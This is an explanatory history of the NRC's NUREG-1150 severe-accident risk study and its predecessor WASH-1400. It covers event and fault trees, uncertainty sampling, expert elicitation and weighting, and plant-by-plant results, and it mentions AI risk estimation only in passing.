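# NUREG-1150: How a Nuclear Study Quantified Severe-Accident Risk, and Its Use as a Model for AI

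## From the Reactor Safety Study to the first draft of NUREG-1150, 1975 to 1987

NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), estimates how often severe accidents might happen at five American nuclear power plants and how much harm they would do. The commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. Its analysts had very few accidents to count, so they calculated the risk from models and, where data were lacking, from the judgments of expert panels, which they recorded as probability distributions. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe also lack a record of past cases, and they cite the study as a precedent.

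### Calculating the frequency of a rare accident

By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none of their cores had melted. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a clean record gives at best an upper bound on the probability of a melt. Suppose melts happen at random, at an average rate of f per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in 300 reactor-years is then e^(−300f). If the rate is one in 100, that chance is 5%, so the record is fair evidence that the true rate is lower. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 74%, and if it is one in 100,000, the chance is 99.7%. The record is therefore consistent with both of these lower rates, although they differ by a factor of 100.

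Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses counts of pump, valve and generator failures, which are far more common than core melts. Analysts list the ways a system can fail and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. They draw event trees, which start from one initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branch on whether each later safeguard works or fails. They also draw fault trees, which work back from a system's failure to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could cause it.

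An invented plant shows the arithmetic. It loses power from the grid once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to do so one time in 50. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The fault tree also contains a fault that would stop both at once, say contaminated fuel in a shared tank, with a probability of 0.001. Together these give about 0.0014 for a total loss of emergency power. The last branch of the event tree is the operators' attempt to restore cooling before the water boils away, which fails one time in ten. The frequency of the whole sequence is

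0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000014 per year,

or about once in 70,000 years.

Failure of the shared tank, which engineers call a common cause failure, accounts for about 70% of that figure. An analyst who overlooked the tank would estimate a frequency of once in 250,000 years. An analyst who knew about the tank, but could only place its probability of failure between 0.0001 and 0.01, would have to report a range from 0.000005 to 0.0001 per year, a factor of about 20.

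Real plants have billions of possible accident sequences, and analysts pick out the ones they think matter. Adding up the frequencies of these sequences gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year in which the core is uncovered and not soon reflooded. The analysts then ask whether the containment, the building around the reactor that is meant to hold in radioactive material, would survive. If it would not, they estimate the source term, which is the fractions of the core's radioactive material that escape and the timing, height and energy of the release. They use the source term to estimate the harm to people downwind. Risk in this literature is frequency multiplied by consequence, so an accident that would kill 100 people and happens once in 10,000 years contributes 0.01 deaths per year.

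### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an upper bound on the consequences of a large reactor accident. It gave no probability, because experts did not think they could estimate one. The AEC returned to the problem in 1972, when it needed a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the AEC, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

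The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of core melt accidents in commercial nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the regulatory duties of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the study appeared as an NRC report. Rasmussen's team modelled two plants, Surry in Virginia, which has pressurised-water reactors, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which has boiling-water reactors. They then extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

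The Reactor Safety Study's main finding was that core melts were more likely than experts had believed, but that their consequences outside the plant were significantly smaller. Earlier studies had deliberately maximised the consequences. Rasmussen's team instead allowed for the material that would settle on surfaces inside the containment, or stay in the soil if the molten core ate through the concrete floor. The modelling also identified a check valve problem as the largest contributor to the melt probability of the pressurised-water reactor, and by 1978 operators had dealt with it at the reactors concerned.

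Most readers saw only the Executive Summary, which compared nuclear power with other dangers. It stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. It also put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion for a person living near a reactor, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicle accidents. These comparisons counted deaths soon after an accident but not later cancers. The team estimated that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five in either direction.

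### The Lewis Committee

The NRC praised the study as a realistic assessment when it was published, but critics attacked its substance and its handling of comments on the draft. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the agency, wrote to express misgivings, particularly about the Executive Summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as newcomers to the dispute.

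Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core melt probability in WASH-1400 was too high or too low. They were certain that the uncertainty factor of five given by Rasmussen's team was much too small, but they declined to offer a better number. Their reasons included sparse data and an inability to quantify common cause failures.

The clearest case was a calculation of the chance that three adjacent control rods would fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. For a low estimate, Rasmussen's team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻¹². For a high estimate, the team assumed that all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives 10⁻⁶. It then took the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. The committee saw no reason why the truth should lie midway between these models on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average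 would have been several hundred times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the committee wrote. It conceded that the calculation mattered no more to the overall result than many others, but critics attacked this one because its mathematics was explicit enough for them to prove it wrong.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 supplied another example. Four relief valves that the operators needed to keep the pressure down failed after five and a half hours. A much earlier failure would have been more dangerous, so WASH-1400 estimated its probability. It assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment and had an average life of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance of an earlier failure. The valves had failed because the air tank that drove them ran empty. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same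 reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

The trees also could not include every accident sequence, a limitation now called completeness uncertainty. The committee asked whether a missing sequence could double or triple the total risk, and found that nobody had identified such a sequence in the three years after WASH-1400 was published. Some members still had what they called a nagging uncertainty that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. The committee as a whole was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to the risk as the study implied.

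Critics also complained that Rasmussen's team had extended its results from two reactors to 100 without allowing for the added uncertainty, and that the text was so obscure that outsiders could hardly follow a calculation through it. The team had also reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. The median is lower than the mean in the skewed distributions the team used, so these readers underestimated the failure rate.

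The committee defended Rasmussen's team against critics of its frequent use of subjective probabilities, which are numbers that express someone's degree of belief. The committee considered this use necessary and legitimate, and observed that racetrack odds, which are purely opinion, match the results remarkably well over the long run. The team had supplied judgments only for individual steps, not for the probability of a core melt as a whole, and many of these judgments came from engineers who knew the type of event. The committee wanted extra caution where no experience existed, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

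Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* did not accept that the direction of the error was unknown. Drawing on critiques for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, it concluded that the mean risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but not in the other one, that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The two reviews agreed on the error bars, and Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

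Despite this, the committee called the method sound and urged the NRC to adopt it more widely and more quickly. It recommended using event trees and fault trees to rank safety problems, test existing rules and evaluate new designs. It generally advised against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data.

The NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman sent Congress a policy statement dated 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said they did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. They supported wider use of PRA, but with restrictions. Staff could use the WASH-1400 probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. In practice, however, the episode significantly discouraged the use of PRA at the agency.

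### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident therefore supported using PRA to identify sources of risk, though it did little to settle whether PRA's absolute risk estimates were right.

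Two major investigations followed, one led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, for President Carter, and the other by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC. Both recommended that the agency use PRA more alongside its traditional methods, which did not involve probabilities. Rogovin's group also wanted licensing to cover accidents in which several systems fail, and asked for probabilistic goals that would define how safe was "safe enough". The NRC started a large research programme on the physics of melting cores, and by the mid-1980s the programme had produced a new set of computer models for estimating source terms.

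In August 1986 the commissioners adopted safety goals, which limited risk to the public relative to the risks people already run. A person's annual risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed one thousandth of the background rate of accidental death. WASH-1400 had put that background rate at one in 1,600 per year, which would make the limit about one in 1.6 million. Checking a plant against such a limit requires an absolute estimate of risk, the kind of number the commissioners had disowned in 1979, rather than a ranking of the plant's weak points. If the estimate's uncertainty range includes the limit, the judgment of whether the plant meets the goal depends on how well the analysts have described that uncertainty.

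### The 1987 draft and its critics

Work on new estimates began in 1985. The NRC wanted to update WASH-1400 with a decade of better data and models, and to include quantitative estimates of uncertainty. The earlier study's treatment of uncertainty had been a main target of criticism. The NRC issued the first draft of NUREG-1150, titled *Reactor Risk Reference Document*, for comment in February 1987.

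The draft received 55 sets of comments, totalling about 800 pages, and three organised peer reviews. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had served on the Lewis Committee, led a panel on the method of estimating uncertainty. William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, chaired another, which reported in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Findings of the Peer Review Panel on the Draft Reactor Risk* (1988). The NRC sponsored both panels, but Kastenberg's worked independently of the agency and called its own meetings. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, organised the third review under Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory.

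Much of the criticism concerned how the analysts had obtained expert judgments and used them to express uncertainty. Later reviewers' praise for changes to the study indicates where the first draft had been weak. Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, sent the commissioners the NRC's file of these reviewers' comments. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside advisers, wrote that the second draft had corrected many known deficiencies in the questioning of experts. Kouts and the members of a later review committee welcomed the more disciplined procedure and the effort to consult people beyond those producing the study. LeSage's committee found that the study now gave a balanced account of central estimates and uncertainties.

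Two results show how much the estimates depended on the experts and the procedure. For the type of containment used at Peach Bottom, the experts behind the first draft had predicted a large probability of early failure in a severe accident. A different group, consulted for the second draft, was divided between those who thought early failure likely and those who thought it unlikely. The first draft had also treated direct containment heating, in which molten fuel sprays out of the reactor vessel and heats the surrounding air, as a major contributor to risk at some pressurised-water plants, but its share was significantly smaller in the second. The advisory committee said that neither difference came from any major change in what was known about the physics.

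The NRC could not fix this by editing the report, because the judgments were inputs to the risk calculation. Its contractors used a formal procedure to elicit judgments from new expert panels, and they substantially revised the analyses. They also incorporated recent changes at the plants, new research on severe accidents, and improvements in method they had identified while preparing the first draft. The NRC issued the second draft for peer review in June 1989. LeSage's committee called it "essentially a new study" and considered the 1987 version obsolete. The NRC's staff agreed and recommended that nobody use the earlier results.

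## How the final study calculated risk and questioned experts, 1988 to 1990

The second draft and the final version of NUREG-1150 share almost all their technical analysis. For both, the NRC's contractors modelled five plants as they stood in about March 1988. They modelled Surry and Peach Bottom again and added Zion in Illinois, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi.

The contractors split the analysis into four calculations because there were too many possible accidents to simulate each one from the first failure to the resulting deaths, and nobody had a detailed model of many of the physical processes. After each of the first three calculations, they grouped similar accidents and passed only the groups on to the next. A fifth calculation combined the results.

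### Five linked calculations

The analysts first estimated accident frequency, using event trees and fault trees to work out which combinations of failures would damage the core and how often each would occur. They took most failure rates from the operating records of all American commercial reactors, but used a plant's own record for important equipment when it differed significantly. They put more effort into common cause failures than analysts had in earlier assessments. They then sorted the accident sequences into "plant damage states", groups in which the same safety systems still work and conditions in the reactor are similar. One group covers station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power.

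For each plant damage state, the analysts next used another event tree to model what could happen as the core melted, such as whether hydrogen would burn, whether the reactor vessel would fail while still at high pressure, and whether the containment would hold. They drew the probabilities from experiments, computer simulations and expert panels. They then sorted the outcomes into "accident progression bins", mainly by whether and when the containment failed. At a pressurised-water plant, "early" failure means that the containment fails before the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel or within a few minutes afterwards.

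The third calculation gives the source term. Detailed computer codes were too slow to run for every bin, and none covered all the relevant processes, so the analysts wrote simpler codes that multiplied a series of fractions. In an invented example, if 80% of the iodine leaves the fuel, half of that gets out of the reactor's pipes, and a tenth of what leaves the pipes escapes from the containment, the release is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4% of the iodine in the core. The codes did this for nine chemical classes of radioactive material, and the analysts sorted the results into 30 to 60 source term groups.

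The fourth calculation estimated the harm outside the plant for each source term group. A computer model simulated the plume moving downwind in about 160 representative weather conditions, based on a year of measurements at the site, and calculated radiation doses to the local population. The standard case assumed that 99.5% of the people within ten miles would evacuate. The model then estimated how many people would die within a year and how many would die later from cancer.

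The fifth calculation, risk integration, adds everything up. For one measure of harm, such as deaths within a year of the accident, the risk is

R = Σ f(d) × p(b|d) × p(s|b) × c(s).

Here R is the expected number of deaths per year of operation, and f(d) is the frequency of plant damage state d. The term p(b|d) is the probability that an accident in that state ends in accident progression bin b, and p(s|b) is the probability that an accident in bin b produces a release in source term group s. The last term, c(s), is the average number of deaths from such a release over all weather conditions. The sign Σ means that the analysts add the product for every combination of d, b and s.

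Zion's results show one link of this chain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a mean core damage frequency of 0.00034 per year for the plant, and a mean probability of 0.014 that the containment would fail early if the core were damaged. The frequency of core damage with early containment failure is therefore about

0.00034 × 0.014 = 0.0000048 per year,

or once in 210,000 years. The 0.014 is itself an average over plant damage states, weighted by their frequency:

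| Plant damage state at Zion | Mean frequency per million years | Probability of early containment failure | Early failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 314 | 0.014 | 4.4 |
| Station blackout | 9.3 | 0.025 | 0.23 |
| Other transients | 13.6 | 0.012 | 0.16 |

A blackout is almost twice as likely as a loss of coolant to end in early failure, but it contributes far less to the total because it is much rarer. The table leaves out a small group of accidents in which radioactive material escapes through pipes that bypass the containment. The analysts counted these separately.

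### Carrying whole distributions through the chain

The product of two averages does not show how wrong it might be. The analysts' 90% range for Zion's core damage frequency ran from 0.00011 to 0.00084 per year, a factor of almost eight, and each later step added more uncertainty. Multiplying all the high values together would not give a sensible upper limit, because if three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of exceeding their high value, the chance that all three do is only one in 8,000.

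Inputs that depend on each other cause a further problem. Suppose a plant has two identical diesel generators, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that generators of this type fail one time in 100 or three times in 100. The average is 0.02, and squaring it gives a probability of 0.0004 that both fail. This is too low, because both generators have the same failure rate, whichever it is. The correct probability is the average of 0.01² and 0.03², which is 0.0005.

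The analysts avoided these problems by running the calculation many times, each time with a different set of input values drawn from probability distributions. They chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer runs than ordinary random sampling. To make 100 runs, an analyst divides each input's distribution into 100 intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each. The analyst then assigns each input's values to the runs in random order, one per run, but pairs values deliberately where two inputs should rise and fall together. This method always includes exactly one value from the top 1% of each input's distribution, whereas 100 ordinary random draws have a 37% chance of including none.

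Each run was a complete risk calculation, and all the runs were equally probable. The analysts could therefore rank the results to find the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, or average them to get the mean. They could also pick out a few unusually high results and look for the inputs responsible. Regression, a statistical method, helped identify the inputs that mattered most, but how much it explained varied. It accounted for about 75% of the variation in early deaths at Surry, but only about 30% of the variation in later cancer deaths at Sequoyah.

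When results spread over several powers of ten, a few high ones can determine the mean. If 95 of 100 runs give a risk of 0.1 deaths per million years and the other five give 100, the median is 0.1, but the mean is about 5.1, and the five high runs account for 98% of it. If a new sample had three such runs instead of five, the mean would fall to 3.1 while the median stayed the same.

Grand Gulf's core damage frequency is a real but milder example. The median was 1.2 per million years and the mean was 4.0. When the analysts repeated the calculation with single values, mostly means, they got 2.1, which falls between the two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that an estimated mean could be off by about a factor of two just because of which values the sampling had drawn, so it based some of its conclusions on medians or whole distributions.

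### Questioning the experts

Sampling needs a probability distribution for every uncertain input. For many equipment failures the analysts could derive one from plant records, but nobody had such records for the behaviour of a molten core. To fill these gaps, the contractors questioned experts using the procedure in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* by Hora and Iman (1989), who both contributed to the study. Its principles include choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid bias, documenting their reasoning fully and preserving the uncertainty in their answers.

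The analysts first chose the questions, which they called issues. Time, money and computer capacity limited the number, so the analysts chose only inputs that were very uncertain, seemed important to risk and had no widely accepted data. They drew an initial list from the first draft's results, and the experts could change it. The panels eventually considered 28 issues. Project staff and other laboratory specialists set the distributions for less important inputs.

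Three of the issues were:

- How often would the seals on the reactor coolant pumps fail if they lost their cooling, and how large would the leak be?
- How far would the pressure in the containment rise when the molten core broke through the reactor vessel?
- At what pressure would the containment fail, and in what way?

The last two went to different panels, one of experts on accident physics and one of experts on structures. The analysts needed both answers because the containment fails when the pressure on it exceeds its strength.

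Seven panels of three to ten experts took part. The analysts looked for evidence of recognised expertise, such as publications in refereed journals, and chose people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. They expected mixed panels to consider more sides of a problem and so give better answers. However, only five of the 53 entries in the study's list of panel members give a university as the employer. One member, Joseph Murphy of the NRC, was also one of the three managers of the whole project. Another, Robert Budnitz, had helped write the Lewis Committee's critique of the Reactor Safety Study.

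Specialists in decision analysis then trained the experts to express what they knew as probabilities. The trainers explained that people tend to be overconfident and so give ranges that are too narrow. They had the experts practise on almanac questions with known answers, because earlier research had found that such feedback reduces some biases. They also trained the interviewers, so that they would all question the experts in the same way.

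At the first full meeting, the analysts defined each issue precisely, including what to assume about the rest of the accident, so that the experts would all answer the same question. Outside researchers and plant representatives presented their views of the evidence, often over several days. The analysts also suggested ways to break each issue into parts, since people answer several simple questions more accurately than one complicated one.

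The experts had one to four months to prepare. They could run calculations, search for more data or break the issue down differently, and some panels met again to exchange information. At a final meeting each expert explained their method, and these discussions often led others to revise their views. The experts did not discuss their probabilities, because people in a group may shift their answers towards the majority without noticing.

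Interviewers then questioned the experts, nearly always one at a time. One interviewer knew how to elicit probabilities and another knew the technical subject. Meeting separately kept colleagues from influencing the expert and left time to go into detail. The interviewers recorded each expert's reasoning along with the numbers, so that readers could see why experts disagreed.

Afterwards the analysts turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions within each panel, giving every expert equal weight. Each expert checked his or her own distribution and the written explanation for misunderstandings.

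Averaging the experts' distributions keeps their disagreement visible. Suppose three of six experts are confident that a containment wall would melt through and the other three are confident that it would not. The average distribution for the probability of melt-through then has two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. About half of the runs draw a high value and half a low one, so the disagreement widens the range of the final risk. The mean is about 0.5, even though none of the six experts believes that figure. A panel on Peach Bottom's containment split in roughly this way.

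The NRC still relies on formal elicitation, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) gives its current advice.

### Equal weights or tested accuracy

The NRC justified weighting the experts equally by citing many studies in which this simple method had performed best. At about the same time, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, was developing an alternative. In his method, experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will later learn. Each expert receives two scores.

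One score measures statistical accuracy. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. If seven or more do, the expert is either badly overconfident or very unlucky, because a well-calibrated expert would have only about a one in 110,000 chance of that result. The other score measures information and is higher when the expert's distributions are narrower. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, but experts whose accuracy score falls below a threshold get no weight.

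Experts are worth testing because their performance varies widely. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the method since 2006. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies, as measured by the product of accuracy and information. That comparison favors performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test the result. They therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

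The performance-weighted distributions outperformed the equally weighted ones overall because they were more informative. On questions not used to set the weights, they were about twice as informative but less statistically accurate. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, their accuracy score was about three quarters of the score for equal weights.

Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

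Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both should get the same weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails then drops to 0.32, although the removed result it is tested on is a tail. The objection is sound, but it does not explain why performance weights also lost statistical accuracy in Colson and Cooke's own test.

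Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several methods of producing a single best guess with averaging the experts' medians. The median of an equally weighted distribution improved predictions by 29%, and the median of a performance-weighted one improved them by 58%. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who have an interest in the method, although their data include many studies that other organisations commissioned.

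Equal weighting was a reasonable choice for NUREG-1150. Most of the evidence for weighting experts by their performance came later. The main advantage of performance weights is that they produce narrower distributions, and the best-established complaint about the Reactor Safety Study was that its ranges were too narrow. NUREG-1150 lost more by not testing its experts. The almanac questions gave them practice, but the analysts did not use the questions to score anyone, so readers cannot tell how reliable the experts' probabilities were. Suitable test questions would have been hard to find for molten cores, but they exist for other parts of the problem. In a later joint project on how radioactive material disperses in the air, the NRC and the European Union tested experts on 23 such questions.

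### What the uncertainty ranges leave out

The published ranges for deaths and other harm outside the plant cover only part of the uncertainty. The analysts had no time to sample the inputs to the consequence calculation, such as how fast particles settle from the plume or how many cancers a given dose causes. The model varied the weather, and the analysts separately tried several assumptions about evacuation, but each run otherwise used fixed values.

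The study's distributions also combine two kinds of uncertainty, and the analysts made no consistent effort to show how much each contributed. Data uncertainty concerns the value of a quantity, such as a physical or chemical property. Model uncertainty arises because nobody fully understands how such quantities combine to produce an effect such as a pressure rise in the containment. Without that breakdown, it is harder to tell whether better measurements would narrow a range or whether researchers first need a better theory.

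The ranges do not include completeness uncertainty, which comes from risks missing from the model. The analysts covered only accidents that begin at full power, and they considered fires and earthquakes at only two plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also lists factors that such assessments cannot measure well, including sabotage, differences in how well companies manage safety, and some harmful actions by operators. More sampling would not have captured what was missing, because each run can only vary inputs that are already in the model.

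The NRC calls the final distributions subjective because many of their inputs were. An appendix describes an expert's distribution as one "of belief rather than of knowledge" and states that the true value may lie outside the panel's entire range. A 95th percentile from the study is therefore the value that the analysts thought 95% likely not to be exceeded, given their models and the panels' averaged opinions, and accident records have not confirmed it as a limit.

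## What the study found and how its numbers have fared, 1990 to 2026

At Surry, the analysts put the mean core damage frequency at 40 per million years of operation, or once in 25,000 years. The median was 23, and the 90% range ran from 6.8 to 130. These figures cover only accidents that start inside the plant, excluding fires and earthquakes. For the same accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as 46.

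The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, so it is fairer to compare the two medians, 46 and 23. Two large changes had opposite effects on the estimate. Engineers had learned that the seals on reactor coolant pumps can fail when they lose cooling, which raised the estimated frequency of small coolant leaks tenfold. But Surry now had connections between the safety systems of its two reactors, so each could use the other's pumps and water. The analysts estimated that these connections cut the core damage frequency to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

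Taylor (1990), in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, sent the commissioners two reviews of the second draft, one by Herbert Kouts's committee and one by Leo LeSage's committee at the American Nuclear Society. Kouts's committee noticed that the uncertainty had barely changed since the Reactor Safety Study. Surry's 95th percentile was 5.6 times the median, compared with 5.8 times in the older study. The Lewis Committee had called the older study's error bars much too narrow. Better data may since have reduced the true uncertainty to about that size, or the new range may also be too narrow.

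Estimates of what happens after a core melts changed more. Rasmussen's team had assumed that every core melt would breach the containment. NUREG-1150 estimated that the containment would hold in 81% of core damage accidents at Surry, 74% at Zion and 66% at Sequoyah. Most of the risk at Surry came from accidents that bypass the containment, although these made up only 8% of the core damage frequency.

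At all five plants, the estimated risks of prompt death and fatal cancer for people living nearby were well below the safety goals. LeSage's committee found that this held even at the 95th percentile. The NRC's staff had also proposed a limit of one large release per million years. The central estimates met that limit at every plant, but the 95th percentiles for Sequoyah and Zion slightly exceeded it.

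None of these comparisons includes earthquakes. The contractors had calculated the harm outside the plants from earthquake-caused accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom, but the NRC did not publish those results. LeSage's committee agreed with that decision because the available earthquake estimates differed widely and the earthquake itself might do far more harm than the radiation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review of NUREG-1150, "Severe Accident Risks"* (1990) disagreed because the results might reveal weaknesses in containment systems.

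### Zion's shared cooling system

Zion had the highest estimate of the five plants, a mean of 340 per million years, and about 85% of it came from a single weakness. The plant had two ways to cool the seals on its reactor coolant pumps: carrying heat away from the seals and injecting water into them. Both depended on the component cooling water system, whose pumps and valves all fed one shared pipe. If that system failed, the seals could overheat and leak, and the pumps that should have replaced the lost water would also fail because they needed the same cooling.

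Commonwealth Edison, which ran Zion, promised changes in 1989. It would keep hoses, fittings and tools near the pumps that inject the water, so that workers could connect another water supply to the pumps' oil coolers. It would also write formal procedures for the emergency and fit heat-resistant rings in each coolant pump's seals when that pump came up for maintenance. By October 1990 the company had made some of these changes, and the analysts' new estimate was about 60 per million years.

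The recalculation does not prove that core damage at Zion became almost six times rarer. But engineers could confirm the shared pipe by looking at the plant, and the hoses were worth having whether the true frequency was 340 or 34. Kouts's committee thought the most important use of PRA was to find weaknesses that owners can fix.

### Two earthquake studies of Surry

To estimate how often an earthquake would damage the core, analysts need to know how often the ground at the site will shake with a given force. They had little data on strong earthquakes in the eastern United States, so they relied heavily on expert judgment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced one set of estimates for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced another. The analysts used both sets in the same model of Surry, with the same equipment failure rates. The table shows the results,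 in core damage accidents per million years.

| Cause of core damage at Surry | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents starting inside the plant | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore estimates | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI estimates | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |
| Fires | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |

Kouts's committee traced most of the gap between the two earthquake means to one person. Livermore had asked five seismologists to weight eight models of how shaking fades with distance. Four gave one of the models no weight, but the fifth, who had devised it, gave it full weight. Livermore averaged the five opinions equally, so the model received a weight of 20%, which was enough to raise the mean substantially. Suppose, for example, that four experts' models imply 10 accidents per million years and a fifth expert's implies 500.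 The average is 108, about ten times the four experts' figure.

EPRI's seismologists instead agreed on weights for three models based on how well each fitted the data. They gave half the weight to a model tested against nearly 600 recordings from the eastern United States. This kept any one person from dominating the result, but it may have understated the uncertainty, because EPRI allowed for very little doubt about how shaking fades with distance.

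With Livermore's estimates, earthquakes damage Surry's core three times as often as accidents that start inside the plant, but with EPRI's they damage it less often than those accidents do. The plant's weak points rank in the same order with either set of estimates. First are the ceramic insulators in the switchyard, which would break and cut off power from the grid. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought this agreement supported a simpler way to search plants for seismic weaknesses without a full PRA.

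In 2012 EPRI, the NRC and the Department of Energy issued a joint model of earthquake sources to replace those in use since the 1980s. It draws on more than 400 years of data, according to World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences*.

### Peach Bottom's divided panel

In a severe accident at Peach Bottom, the molten core could fall to the floor of the drywell, the steel-walled chamber around the reactor, then spread to the wall and melt through it. The panel split about evenly on whether this would happen, and Kouts's committee noted that each member's answer hardly changed with the conditions of the accident.

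The disagreement strongly affected the results. The mean probability of early containment failure from all causes was 56%, and dropped to 20% when the analysts removed this mechanism. Accidents in which the wall melted through accounted for about 90% of the estimated deaths. The committee warned that the average depended critically on who sat on the panel. On an evenly divided panel of six, replacing one member who expects failure with one who does not moves the average from a half to a third.

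Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleagues studied the question for the NRC in reports published in 1991 and 1993. They broke the problem into physical steps, such as how much melt would pour out, how deep and hot it would be when it reached the wall, and how the steel would respond. They concluded that the wall was very unlikely to fail if water covered the floor, but should be expected to fail if the floor was dry. Each half of the panel had been right about one of these conditions, and the panel's average failure probability of about 0.5 was a poor estimate for either.

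### Missing accidents and very low estimates

Kouts's committee listed sabotage, poor management, accidents during shutdown, rupture of the reactor vessel and some effects of ageing among the study's omissions. It was particularly concerned about operators who misread an accident and take harmful action, as happened at Three Mile Island. The analysts had modelled operators who fail to take a necessary step, but had mostly left out operators who take a wrong one. The committee thought that serious errors of this kind might be as frequent as ruptures of steam generator tubes, on which analysts had spent much effort.

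Even the human errors in the model were hard to quantify. If the control rods fail to shut down a boiling-water reactor, the operators have only a few minutes to start injecting a boron solution to shut it down. One team estimated a 2% chance that operators at Peach Bottom would fail to do this, and another team estimated a 0.01% chance for Grand Gulf. Yet errors should be more likely at Grand Gulf, where the operators had to fetch keys first and the analysts assumed that only two would be in the control room at the start, compared with three at Peach Bottom. The 200-fold difference therefore probably comes from the teams and their methods.

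Omitted accidents matter most when the estimated core damage frequency is low. If, for example, accidents missing from the model would damage the core five times per million years, including them would raise Surry's mean of 40 by an eighth but more than double Grand Gulf's mean of 4. Kouts's committee therefore advised caution about core damage frequencies much below ten per million years, or 1 in 100,000 per year. The NRC printed a similar warning beside its results and extended it to estimated risks of 1 in 10 million per year or less.

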